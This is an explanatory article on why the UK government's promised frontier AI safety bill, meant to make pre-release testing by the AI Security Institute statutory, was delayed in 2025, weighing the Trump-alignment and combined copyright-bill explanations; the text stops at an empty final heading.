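# Why the UK's frontier AI bill was delayed: Peter Kyle's explanations in 2025

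## What the government had promised

The UK's Labour Party promised a frontier AI bill in 2024, but Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for it, never brought it to Parliament. The bill was meant to place binding safety duties on the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Kyle led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from July 2024, when Labour won power, until September 2025. Two explanations for the delay circulated in 2025. One was that ministers wanted to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration in the United States, and the other was that they wanted a larger bill covering copyright as well as safety. How well either explanation holds up depends partly on what the original plan contained and how close it came to becoming a bill.

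### The manifesto and the King's Speech

*Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The chapter gave no further detail, but the party had given some elsewhere. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that Kyle had promised in February 2024 a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, described the party's pre-election position in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, in terms that Kyle would repeat in office. Labour would turn the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law, without disrupting them, and make sure that the companies kept to them.

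Once in government, Labour had to turn its manifesto into a legislative programme, which governments set out in the King's Speech. Ministers write the speech, and the monarch reads it at the opening of each session of Parliament. It typically lists the bills the government intends to introduce in that session. A session lasts around 12 months, according to the UK government's *What is the King's Speech and what does it mean for me?*, although no rule fixes its length, and there are normally five between general elections. A bill named in the speech therefore has a rough deadline, the end of the session.

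On 17 July 2024 the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the titles of planned bills in square brackets after the relevant pledges. The sentence before the AI pledge ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]", but no title follows the AI pledge itself. Reuters counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and noted that on AI the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". Bird & Bird found no details of the AI law in the background briefing notes either.

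Within two weeks of the election, the wording of the promise had changed from "introducing" to "seek to establish". That may have been ordinary caution about a difficult subject, although Kyle could get a bill onto the programme quickly when he wanted one. In November 2024, he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had received a classified briefing on cybersecurity on his first day in office and had asked within a couple of days for an additional bill on the subject (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024).

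### The institute and the voluntary commitments

The plan relied on two things that Labour had inherited from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. One was the AI Safety Institute, which his government founded in 2023 and which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). Its researchers work inside government, testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and studying how to make them safer. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 21 November 2024 that AISI had privileged access to models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both before and after release. He said it had that week shared a detailed report on its pre-release testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hansard records the debate under the title *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee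 Report)* (2024).

AISI had this access because the companies chose to give it. Two years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that AISI was still not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, or that anything happens when its assessment differs from the company's.

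The government also inherited promises that AI companies had made at two international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give AISI the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At the second summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the signatories, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China.

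The Bletchley agreement was about letting outsiders test a model, while the Seoul commitments, made by four times as many companies, were largely about what each company would do in-house. Neither was legally binding. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the expert report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

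### The narrow bill

Kyle set out what the law would contain three times within a month: to the Lords committee on 5 November 2024, at a Financial Times conference the next day, and to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December. The last account is the fullest. When the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him for the bill's key components, he named only two (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024, question 44). The plan is therefore best called the narrow bill.

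The first was to put the companies' existing voluntary commitments "on to a statutory footing", that is, to make them law. Kyle gave no more detail in the Commons, but he had earlier told the Lords committee that companies would be under "a compulsion" to hand over their models so that the institute could test them before release.

The second was to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Kyle wanted its objectives set in statute so that it would have a long-term future and stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics". He said no minister, "including me", would be able to play games with it.

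Kyle argued for legislation on the basis of what the public would accept. He said frontier AI could do great good but also pose some quite specific dangers, and he doubted that any politician could go on television and justify leaving it to a voluntary code among the companies once people understood how potent it was. The day after the Lords hearing, he had told the Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreement was "working, it's a good code", and he did not argue that the companies were breaking it. The quote comes from the newspaper's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

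He was just as anxious to reassure the industry, which, he remarked, "might be listening". He told the MPs that he was not disrupting the level of regulation that the voluntary arrangements had reached, only writing it into law. This was a fair description for a company that already gave AISI its models, since nothing would change unless it wanted to stop. It was less accurate for any company that had promised access and not provided it. If Politico was right, three of the four Bletchley signatories were in that position as late as April 2024. A reluctant company would presumably have lobbied to keep its freedom to ignore the demands, which the bill would have removed without changing the demands themselves.

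Gardner then asked what happens after a model reaches the market. Kyle answered that AISI would deal with safety before release, and that each existing regulator would then handle AI in its own sector. He said AI was a general-purpose technology that would be used in offices, hospitals and the electricity grid, and he did not want to "tumble into" a law that "tries to name every possible use of it" and ends in over-regulation. Gardner was not wholly satisfied. She pointed out that in healthcare one regulator approves medical devices and another oversees the services that use them, so problems can be missed when responsibility passes between them. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, suggested that Kyle write to the committee about it.

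Kyle later corrected the record. Where he had spoken of "the voluntary code", he asked the committee to read "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". The difference affects how much work the bill still needed. Parliament could more or less have copied a single code into a statute, but these commitments were promises that different groups of companies had made at different meetings, worded as intentions. Somebody would have had to choose among them and redraft the chosen ones as duties that a court could enforce.

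The department also seems not to have settled the central provision, whether safety testing would be compulsory. In the Lords debate of 21 November, sixteen days after Kyle had spoken of compulsion, Vallance answered a question about mandatory safety testing by saying that the existing model, "which has been a voluntary one" and had made big companies want to come to AISI, was "the correct one". In the same speech he committed the government to "new, binding requirements" on the developers of the most advanced models. He may have meant only that a law should preserve the cooperative spirit, but taken at face value, the two ministers' statements differed on whether testing would be compulsory.

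### The timetable and the missing text

On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had originally intended to publish the narrow bill before Christmas 2024 and that it was now unlikely to appear before the summer. The Christmas date is the one most often given for the bill. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) attributed the delay to Trump's election.

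On the record, ministers had been vaguer. Kyle told the Financial Times conference in November that legislation would come in the next year. The newspaper took him to mean that he would present it in the current parliament, which could last until 2029, whereas Tech Monitor wrote "the current parliamentary session", a much tighter deadline. Vallance told the Lords that an "extensive consultation" would be part of the process. Ministers probably could not have fitted one in between 21 November and Christmas, so either the Christmas date had already been dropped or they planned to publish a text first and consult on it afterwards.

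It is also unclear how much of the bill had been written. One of the Guardian's sources said that a version had been ready months earlier. Another, senior source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". That February, Vallance told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". All three statements could be true if officials had written a draft that ministers had not agreed to, but this is a guess.

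A week before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the government was still officially committed to the narrow bill, on a later timetable. On 10 January it had replied to an earlier report on AI governance by the Commons science committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on its proposals, according to a summary by the legal news site SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). On 13 January it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations that Kyle had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. It said that DSIT would consult on legislation and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. The table in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) gives a delivery date of spring 2025. It lists copyright separately,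 and a consultation on copyright was already open.

The government never published a draft of that bill or a threshold for deciding which models it would cover. "The most powerful models" and "the handful of companies" describe the result ministers wanted, but a statute needs a test that a company can apply to its own product, such as the computing power used in training or a score on some measure of ability. The choice of test determines whether the law covers three companies or thirty. The government knew that this question was open. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the promised consultation was to cover how the law would capture the most powerful models.

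Kyle also told neither committee what penalties, if any, a company would face for refusing to submit a model, or for releasing one after a bad test result. Lord Strasburger asked on 5 November whether AISI would "have teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle told the Lords committee that the dangers had to be taken very seriously, that he was swiftly putting AISI on a statutory footing, and that Britain would need to work with other countries. He did not say whether AISI would be able to stop a release.

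## The first reason: staying in step with the Trump administration

The idea that Britain held back the narrow bill to please Washington came from a newspaper report. On 24 February 2025 The Guardian wrote that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align the country with Donald Trump's administration. (The bill then missed its new summer date as well, and a different explanation came with that slip, the wish for a larger bill.)

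There is less evidence for the motive than for the timing of the delay. The newspaper's three Labour sources agreed about the later date, but it attributes the link with Trump to only one of them, who had been briefed on the legislation. This source said that the future of an earlier version of the bill was now uncertain because of Trump, and that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The newspaper quotes the senior source only as saying that the bill was "properly in the background". It says in its own words that Trump's election had led to a rethink, and does not say whether the other two sources agreed.

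The briefed source also combined two worries, that a bill might annoy the White House and that it might put companies off, although either could happen without the other.

Officially, the government still planned to legislate. A spokesperson told the Guardian that ministers remained committed to legislation, were refining their proposals and would hold a public consultation "in due course", whereas in January it had been due "shortly". The February statement had described an approach that would be effective against a fast-evolving technology. The late March statement, which *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025) repeated from the Guardian, described proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment". Press-office language is weak evidence, but it had shifted towards the concern about attractiveness that the unnamed source had described. The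 consultation had still not appeared by 21 July, when the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked in the Lords when the government would publish it (Hansard, 2025).

### What ministers said on the record

Kyle does not appear to have given this reason himself between January and August 2025. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he warned that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* later contrasted this remark with the missing bill. His comments about the United States were mostly about investment and competition. On 26 March, just back from an American trip, he told the Commons that he had told investors and a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia that Britain was "hungry" for the growth AI promised (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). In a July interview, he claimed that the government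 was creating "the best regulatory environment in Europe" and that Britain could overtake America in many areas of technology (UKTN, *Tech Secretary on the potential of UK tech*, 2025).

Kyle did not say he was worried about a bill that AI companies disliked, though a minister with those priorities might well have been. He had come closest to tying British technology law to American consent in December 2024, on a different subject. Asked about algorithms that spread disinformation, he told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Britain could not make online services safe by acting alone, and that it would take "a degree of statecraft" with other countries, particularly the United States.

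Vallance appeared before the same committee on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Jon Pearce asked him whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance replied with his best-known remark, that there was "no Bill at the moment", only a series of discussions about what it might look like. The Guardian rightly used the remark as evidence of how little progress ministers had made, but Vallance was also declining to say whether Trump had anything to do with it. In his previous answer he had said that the government would bring the bill forward and that he could give no more timelines.

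He was more forthcoming when Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked whether British rules would diverge from the European Union's. He said it would be "pretty pointless" to end up with completely bespoke regulation in one country, and that Britain was working closely with both the EU and the US and looking for opportunities to harmonise. He did not offer this as a reason for the delay, though it comes closer to one than anything Kyle said. He also gave the US no more weight than the EU.

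The dates fit the Guardian's account fairly well, although Kyle gave MPs his fullest description of the bill four weeks after Trump's victory in November 2024. On 13 January the government was still planning to consult, with a delivery date of spring. Trump took office on 20 January, and by 11 February Vallance had no date to give.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost model had startled the industry, was in the news during the same weeks, which complicates this explanation. Vallance told the committee that DeepSeek had shown there would be "more than a handful of companies" building large language models, while Labour had promised to regulate a handful. No minister gave DeepSeek as a reason for delay, but it would have been a good reason to reconsider which companies the bill should cover.

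Vallance may also have been narrowing the range of models the bill would cover. On 29 April he told lawmakers that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in all areas. *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025) took this as a sign that ministers were keeping the bill for more advanced technology than people had expected. Such a law would have required little of American companies in 2025. But Vallance had already described the bill in February as aimed at the most advanced models "as you go towards artificial general intelligence", so the idea was not entirely new.

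### Washington and Paris

Other events that winter made the Guardian's explanation easy to believe. On entering office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had served as the blueprint for American policy on AI risk, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). The director of the US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American counterpart, resigned in February, leaving the institute's future in doubt. At the Paris summit, the vice-president, JD Vance, said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

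Britain and the United States then both refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which some 60 countries supported. The Guardian described this as siding with the US. But a government spokesperson told the BBC, in remarks repeated by the Law Gazette, that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security, which is a complaint that the declaration was too weak. That explanation may have been convenient, since it let Britain side with Vance without endorsing his speech, but the refusal to sign is poor evidence that ministers had turned against regulating frontier AI.

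The renaming of AISI a few days later is ambiguous in much the same way. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that it coincided with a deal for the American developer Anthropic to help transform public services. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins wondered in the New Statesman (2025) whether the change from "Safety" to "Security" was a PR move to "cosy up to Elon Musk". Kyle said in a written statement on the day of the Guardian's report that the new name better described what the institute had always done. He added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

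That may have pleased Washington. But Kyle also raised the concerns behind the narrow bill. He wrote that Britain needed to scrutinise all models, wherever they came from, and cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's international report that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

American investment was also at stake. Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had reportedly drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. In September 2025, the month Kyle left DSIT, the two governments announced a Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum covering joint research, aligned policy and shared standards for AI. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and others announced £31 billion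 of investment alongside it. In *Where now for UK AI regulation after 'prosperity deal' aligns it with*, Hersey (2025) concluded from the text that Britain was clearly expected to move closer to America's deregulatory approach, but noted that Britain was in no rush to regulate AI anyway. The September agreement cannot explain a delay from February, but it suggests what ministers stood to lose by antagonising Washington in the months between.

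### Would the bill have put companies off?

Kyle had assured the industry that the bill would not change the level of regulation. Ritchie, arguing for legislation in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, says that most frontier companies have already accepted principles in the Seoul commitments that could largely meet the need for safety rules. If so, it is not obvious why the bill would have made Britain less attractive to them.

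Legal liability is one possible answer. A company that breaks a statutory duty may face a fine or a court order, while breaking a voluntary promise brings only some embarrassment. Even a company that intended to comply would want to know how long AISI could keep a model, and whether a global launch would have to wait for a British test. Nobody outside government could estimate these burdens without a draft of the bill.

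It is harder to see how those costs would drive away investment. If the duty applied to any company offering a powerful model in Britain, as product rules often do, a developer would have to withhold the product to escape it; building its data centre in France would not help. Energy costs and grid access probably mattered far more to anyone choosing where to build than a duty to do what a company had already promised. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* pointed to Britain's carbon taxes and its power prices, which were among the highest in the world. Luke Cavanaugh of the research organisation GovAI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later put industrial electricity prices at three times the American level, and wrote that some data centre projects faced a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. Their paper, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window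 to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), was written as Andy Burnham became prime minister.

Companies might still have opposed the bill for fear of what would follow. Once Parliament has put a testing body and a set of duties into law, a later government can add to them with much less effort than it took to create them, and other countries can copy the model. A company could therefore reasonably resist even an undemanding first step. In December, however, the Labour MP Allison Gardner had put the counterargument to Kyle that the bill was supposed to reduce regulatory uncertainty. Postponing it left companies to guess what the eventual law would contain, so the delay could have unsettled some of the investors it was meant to reassure.

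The risk of retaliation by Washington is a better explanation, because it holds even if the bill would have cost companies little. Nearly all the developers it would have covered were American, and Vance had objected in general terms to foreign governments regulating American companies. If the White House had seen compulsory testing as that kind of regulation, it might have retaliated through tariffs or in the technology talks, even if the companies themselves were content with the bill.

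Even so, the regulations that Vance singled out in Paris were the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection. Kirkwood says the technology talks later stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and the United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Frontier model testing was not among the rules Vance singled out or the disputes Kirkwood describes. Ministers may have been avoiding a dispute that the Trump administration had not started, which would have been prudent enough in February 2025, when it was unclear how far Trump would go.

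The remaining worry is that compulsion might have reduced the access AISI already had. Vallance told the committee it was important that the big companies "want to work with" the institute, and mentioned problems its researchers had found and worked through with developers. A legal duty can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is much less effective at making engineers answer questions candidly or share an early version before they have to. This access has since become more valuable. Cavanaugh and Singer report that in 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models.

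That is a serious argument for drafting the law carefully, but a weaker one for having no law, because a company that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it, perhaps at its own government's request. The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Kyle told Fraser, in *Peter Kyle*, before the American election: that access to Britain's economy and society was "a privilege" for technology companies and "not a right". A government that holds back a bill for fear of seeming unattractive has more or less reversed that position.

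### How others read the delay

In March, Onwurah told the Guardian that her committee had asked Vallance about the missing bill and whether its absence was a response to Vance's and Musk's attacks on Europe's approach to AI. She had understood that the bill was coming soon and was now worried that it was not. Her suspicion carries some weight because she is a Labour MP who had worked with Kyle on the party's technology policies in opposition, but she did not claim to have been told the reason. Lord Holmes, who had reintroduced his own AI bill in the Lords on 4 March, was blunter, saying that the government was now "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

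Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, doubted that Trump was the main cause. They argue in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that Labour had its own reasons for regulating AI companies lightly. The party had made economic growth its first mission and was under pressure over poor forecasts. Matt Clifford's action plan had already urged Britain to keep its advantage over more heavily regulated countries, and ministers had forced out the chair of the competition regulator and replaced him with someone close to the technology sector. This explains the worry about Britain's attractiveness to AI companies better than Trump does. It explains the timing less well, because the government accepted Clifford's plan and promised to consult on the bill in the same document, a week before the inauguration. Ministers evidently thought then that they could have both.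 Pressure over the economy may have changed their minds within a month, but Trump's arrival is the more obvious difference between January and February.

A more favourable interpretation is that Britain was trying to keep a position between the United States and the EU. Vallance's remarks about harmonising with both support this interpretation, as does Critch and Luke's observation that the previous government had looked for a third way between American permissiveness and European regulation. Such a position could be useful, since Cavanaugh and Singer argue that Britain's AI expertise and specialised companies give it leverage with larger powers and something to offer in return for access to the most capable systems.

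The narrow bill was hardly the bespoke national regime that Vallance called pointless. Its duties came from international summits, so Britain could have legislated first without departing far from what had been agreed internationally. Waiting for the United States and the EU to converge also had no clear end point. In December 2026 ministers were still putting international agreement ahead of a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

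## The second reason: a comprehensive bill that included copyright

Copyright entered the government's AI plans through a consultation separate from the narrow bill, which did not cover the subject. The consultation opened in December 2024, when the narrow bill had been due. Developers train AI models on vast amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and ministers asked how the law should treat this. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists their four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception from which rights holders could withdraw their work. The government said it preferred the last option, the copyright opt-out, along with new transparency duties on developers.

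The consultation closed in February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright*, creators argued that developers were already ignoring the law. They wanted to know when companies used their work, control that use and be paid for it. Developers denied infringing copyright and wanted easier access to data. The opt-out would have left it to creators to object. Lord Cashman, a Labour peer who receives royalties himself, said in June that he could not believe jobbing actors and writers would be able to police the internet for people using their material (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

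### The fight over the data bill

The creators' supporters in Parliament turned to the data bill without waiting for the government's response. Ministers had introduced the bill in the Lords in October 2024 to cover matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables, and it contained nothing on copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party affiliation, led a campaign to add a transparency duty. Copyright owners already had the right to sue, but they could hardly use it if they didn't know their work had been copied.

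On 19 May 2025 peers backed one version of her amendment by 287 votes to 118, according to the law firm BCLP. The amendment would have made AI companies tell copyright owners which of their works they had used and how they had obtained them. The Commons rejected it because it "would involve charges on public funds", the only reason given in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Peers tried again, and by early June they had defeated the government five times.

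Ministers mostly argued that the data bill was the wrong place to deal with copyright. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, told MPs on 3 June that both main parties had promised at the election to bring back a bill of this kind, and that neither had said it would cover copyright (Hansard). Kidron replied that the parliamentary clerks had no problem with her amendments. She also recalled that in January 2024, when Labour was in opposition, its spokesperson had hoped to see copyright protection in a different bill, on digital markets. Labour's earlier position is the stronger objection, because the clerks' view shows only that Parliament could use the data bill for this purpose.

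### Kyle's speech of 22 May 2025

Kyle led for the government when the Commons debated the 19 May amendment, and he was unusually apologetic (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). He regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that, by stating a preferred option, he had seemed to some people to take a side before hearing them. When a Labour MP asked him to confirm that the opt-out was dead, he said he had once thought it might bring the two sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case". On 8 June he went a little further, saying he had "mistakenly" named it as his preference, according to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row* (2025).

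He still asked MPs to reject the amendment. He argued that it would give the technology secretary powers without indicating how to use them, so each successor could use them differently. He offered separate legislation, "which I will propose as soon as I can", and expert working groups from both industries on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

Bayo Alaba, a Labour MP, asked when "the promised AI and IP Bill" would arrive. Kyle did not give a date, saying that the legislative programme was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House. Ministers do not normally announce the contents of a King's Speech in advance, so his refusal means little by itself.

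Kyle used the word "comprehensive" several times, always about AI and copyright together. The law he described would cover transparency, payment and enforcement, and would give both AI companies and creators the confidence to invest. Nobody in the hour-long debate mentioned frontier safety, AISI or pre-release testing. When Kyle spoke of an "existential threat", he meant one to the creative sector. The next morning Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says*, likewise presented the promised law as a way to settle the dispute over training data. The speech is therefore good evidence that Kyle wanted a copyright law, but it gives almost no reason to think he had decided to include frontier safety in it.

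### One bill for safety and copyright

That second idea appeared two weeks later, on 7 June, when The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported that Kyle intended to introduce a bill covering both safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. The bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several sources said could come in May 2026, so the delay would be at least a year. An unnamed government source said, "We feel we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright", and added that the work would begin in earnest once the data bill had passed. On this account, ministers already planned to introduce an AI bill and later decided to add copyright to it.

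Kyle confirmed part of this on the record the next day, when he told Sky News that the government would legislate for AI in "the same legislation" that modernised copyright. He did not mention safety in that remark.

Kyle said on 8 June that the government was going to legislate, but the official position was weaker. On 11 June, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister handling the data bill in the Lords, said the government was "looking at the case for more comprehensive AI legislation" to fulfil its manifesto commitment (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). She expected any such law to address AI's effects on the creative sector. It was unclear which commitment she meant. Pinsent Masons took it to be the promise to grow the creative industries, but Labour's manifesto pledge on AI law was to bind the developers of the most powerful models.

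On 25 June the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale asked when ministers planned to bring forward proposals on AI. Bryant answered that as soon as they had proposals they would introduce them "in the usual way" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Whittingdale then asked about licensing. Safety came up only when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson proposed an international AI safety agency based in Britain. Bryant said this was among the things the government was considering.

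### The timetable

Parliament finished with the data bill on 11 June, and it became law on 19 June 2025, the date of Royal Assent. The Act left copyright law as it was, but it obliged the technology secretary to publish an economic impact assessment and a report with proposals on transparency, licensing, technical controls and enforcement. Ministers had first offered to do this within twelve months and cut the period to nine as a concession to the Lords. Counting from Royal Assent gives these dates:

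| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June 2025 | The data bill becomes law |
| 18 December 2025 | Last day for a progress statement to Parliament |
| 18 March 2026 | Last day for the copyright report and impact assessment |
| May 2026 | Possible King's Speech, opening the next session |
| Early 2027 | The comprehensive bill becomes law, if ministers introduce it at once and it takes as long as the data bill |

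The last row is an optimistic extrapolation. The data bill took about eight months, even though both main parties supported nearly all of it. Bryant told MPs in March 2025 that primary legislation on copyright might be 12 to 18 months away, "or even two years. I do not know."

The government had to produce a report by March 2026, but it had no legal deadline for a bill. Kidron had tried to create one with an amendment requiring a ministerial statement and a draft bill within three months of the report (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). Bryant objected that he knew of no law that had ever required a future bill and specified its contents, and that a draft stage would slow things down. MPs rejected that amendment too.

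In December 2024 the narrow bill had two main parts, and according to one Labour source a version already existed. Six months later, those parts were on hold until musicians, publishers and AI companies could agree on copyright. The Act did not require this delay. Ministers could have introduced the narrow bill at any point in the current session, which would last about 22 months, nearly twice the usual length, if the King's Speech came in May 2026.

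Copyright was not the only obstacle. Jones said that good government consults, respects the responses and then sets out its proposals. Ministers had only consulted on copyright, and they had taken none of these steps on frontier safety. Even without copyright, the narrow bill was probably not imminent in June 2025.

### The working groups

The expert groups began meeting in July 2025. Their members included Sony Music, the Publishers Association, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, according to a UK government press release. There was reason to doubt that they would agree quickly, because the previous government had also put AI companies and creative industries in a working group, and it had failed. When Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, brought this up on 10 June, Kyle called out that the Conservatives had cancelled the group. Dinenage said that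 the AI companies had walked away (Hansard).

Kyle also wanted a cross-party group of MPs and peers. He wrote to committee chairs about it on 6 June and to MPs in general the next day. He said in the Liaison Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) that the group would give Parliament "a voice directly into DSIT" as policy developed. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Liaison Committee, complained that the message had gone to an unmonitored inbox late at night and that the plan mixed making policy with scrutinising it. Kyle apologised on 19 June, blaming "our haste to reassure MPs and peers". In October, after Kyle had left DSIT, a minister told the Commons that the government was still setting up the group (Hansard).

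### Was it sensible to combine them?

Saving parliamentary time is the best practical argument for a single bill. Bryant said in June that there were "plenty of other priorities for legislation", and the data bill had shown how much time a copyright dispute could take. The government's chief whip in the Lords complained on 11 June that peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, more than a fifth of them on the final exchanges between the two Houses (Hansard).

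Peers had held up a data bill over copyright, and they might well have done the same to a narrow bill about AI developers introduced that summer. One of them predicted that they would raise the subject "during debates on every Bill". Ministers may have concluded that they could not pass any AI law until they had an answer on copyright. None of them seems to have said so publicly, but it would explain the June plan better than most of what they did say.

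They said instead that both sectors needed one settlement. Bryant compared the issues to a jigsaw. He said a duty to disclose training data would not make "the blindest bit of difference" without enforcement, and licensing would have to work differently for music, words and images. That is a reasonable case for dealing with copyright all at once, but it does not explain why frontier safety belonged in the same law. AISI can test a model for dangerous abilities whether or not its developer paid for the copyrighted works in the training data. In 2024, Kyle had warned MPs against a law that tried to cover too much.

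Combining AI safety and copyright in one bill also meant that neither part could pass until both were ready. The safety duties would have applied to a handful of companies, while the copyright provisions would have affected 2.4 million people working in the creative industries. An MP who supported compulsory testing but opposed the copyright provisions might have had to vote against the whole bill, as might an MP with the opposite views.

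Dinenage had told Kyle on 22 May that future legislation, however welcome, would be "simply too late" for many creative workers because companies were already using their work. Kyle partly agreed. He said that much of the content had already gone into AI models, usually abroad, and that "we cannot turn back time". He took this as a reason to get the law right, though it is at least as good a reason to pass it quickly.

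Kidron complained that ministers kept changing their standard. She said they had rejected one amendment as too comprehensive and now objected that a more modest one was not comprehensive enough, while still offering no timeline. Lord Liddle, one of the few Labour peers to defend the government, told her that she had already won because no government could now ignore creators. She replied that winning would mean getting an amendment into the bill.

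Dinenage and Kidron both wanted a limited measure soon rather than a complete one later. The narrow bill had been a measure of that kind, though neither of them was talking about frontier safety.

Some peers suspected that American pressure was behind the government's position on copyright as well. Lord Pannick, a crossbench lawyer, suggested on 4 June that the position might reflect the Trump administration's concern to protect AI companies (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). He noted that the head of the US Copyright Office had lost her job the day after publishing a report on the importance of respecting copyright. This was speculation, and if he was right, the comprehensive bill was poorly suited to satisfying Washington, since it would eventually have put two sets of duties on American developers instead of the narrow bill's one.

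AI safety campaigners talked more about the delay than about copyright. City AM wrote that they saw the lack of a bill and consultation as more than a bureaucratic delay. In March, before the plan for a larger bill became public, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had criticised the repeated postponement of the consultation, arguing that it went against what people wanted.

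The evidence for that was *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It covered 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024, with answers weighted to match the population. In the survey, 88% thought it important that "the government or regulators – and not just private companies –" should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The Guardian described this as a power for the government, leaving out regulators. In a separate question, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey.

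The sample is good, and the majority is too large to dismiss. But people readily call a power important when the question mentions no drawback, and the survey did not ask them to choose between a quick safety law and a slower one that included copyright. Most of the survey concerned particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars and cancer scans, although the researchers chose the powers with a possible AI bill in mind. Kyle had never said the narrow bill would let AISI take a dangerous product off the market. The survey also asked about access to developers' safety information, which was closer to what that bill offered.

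## What happened to the bill after Kyle left

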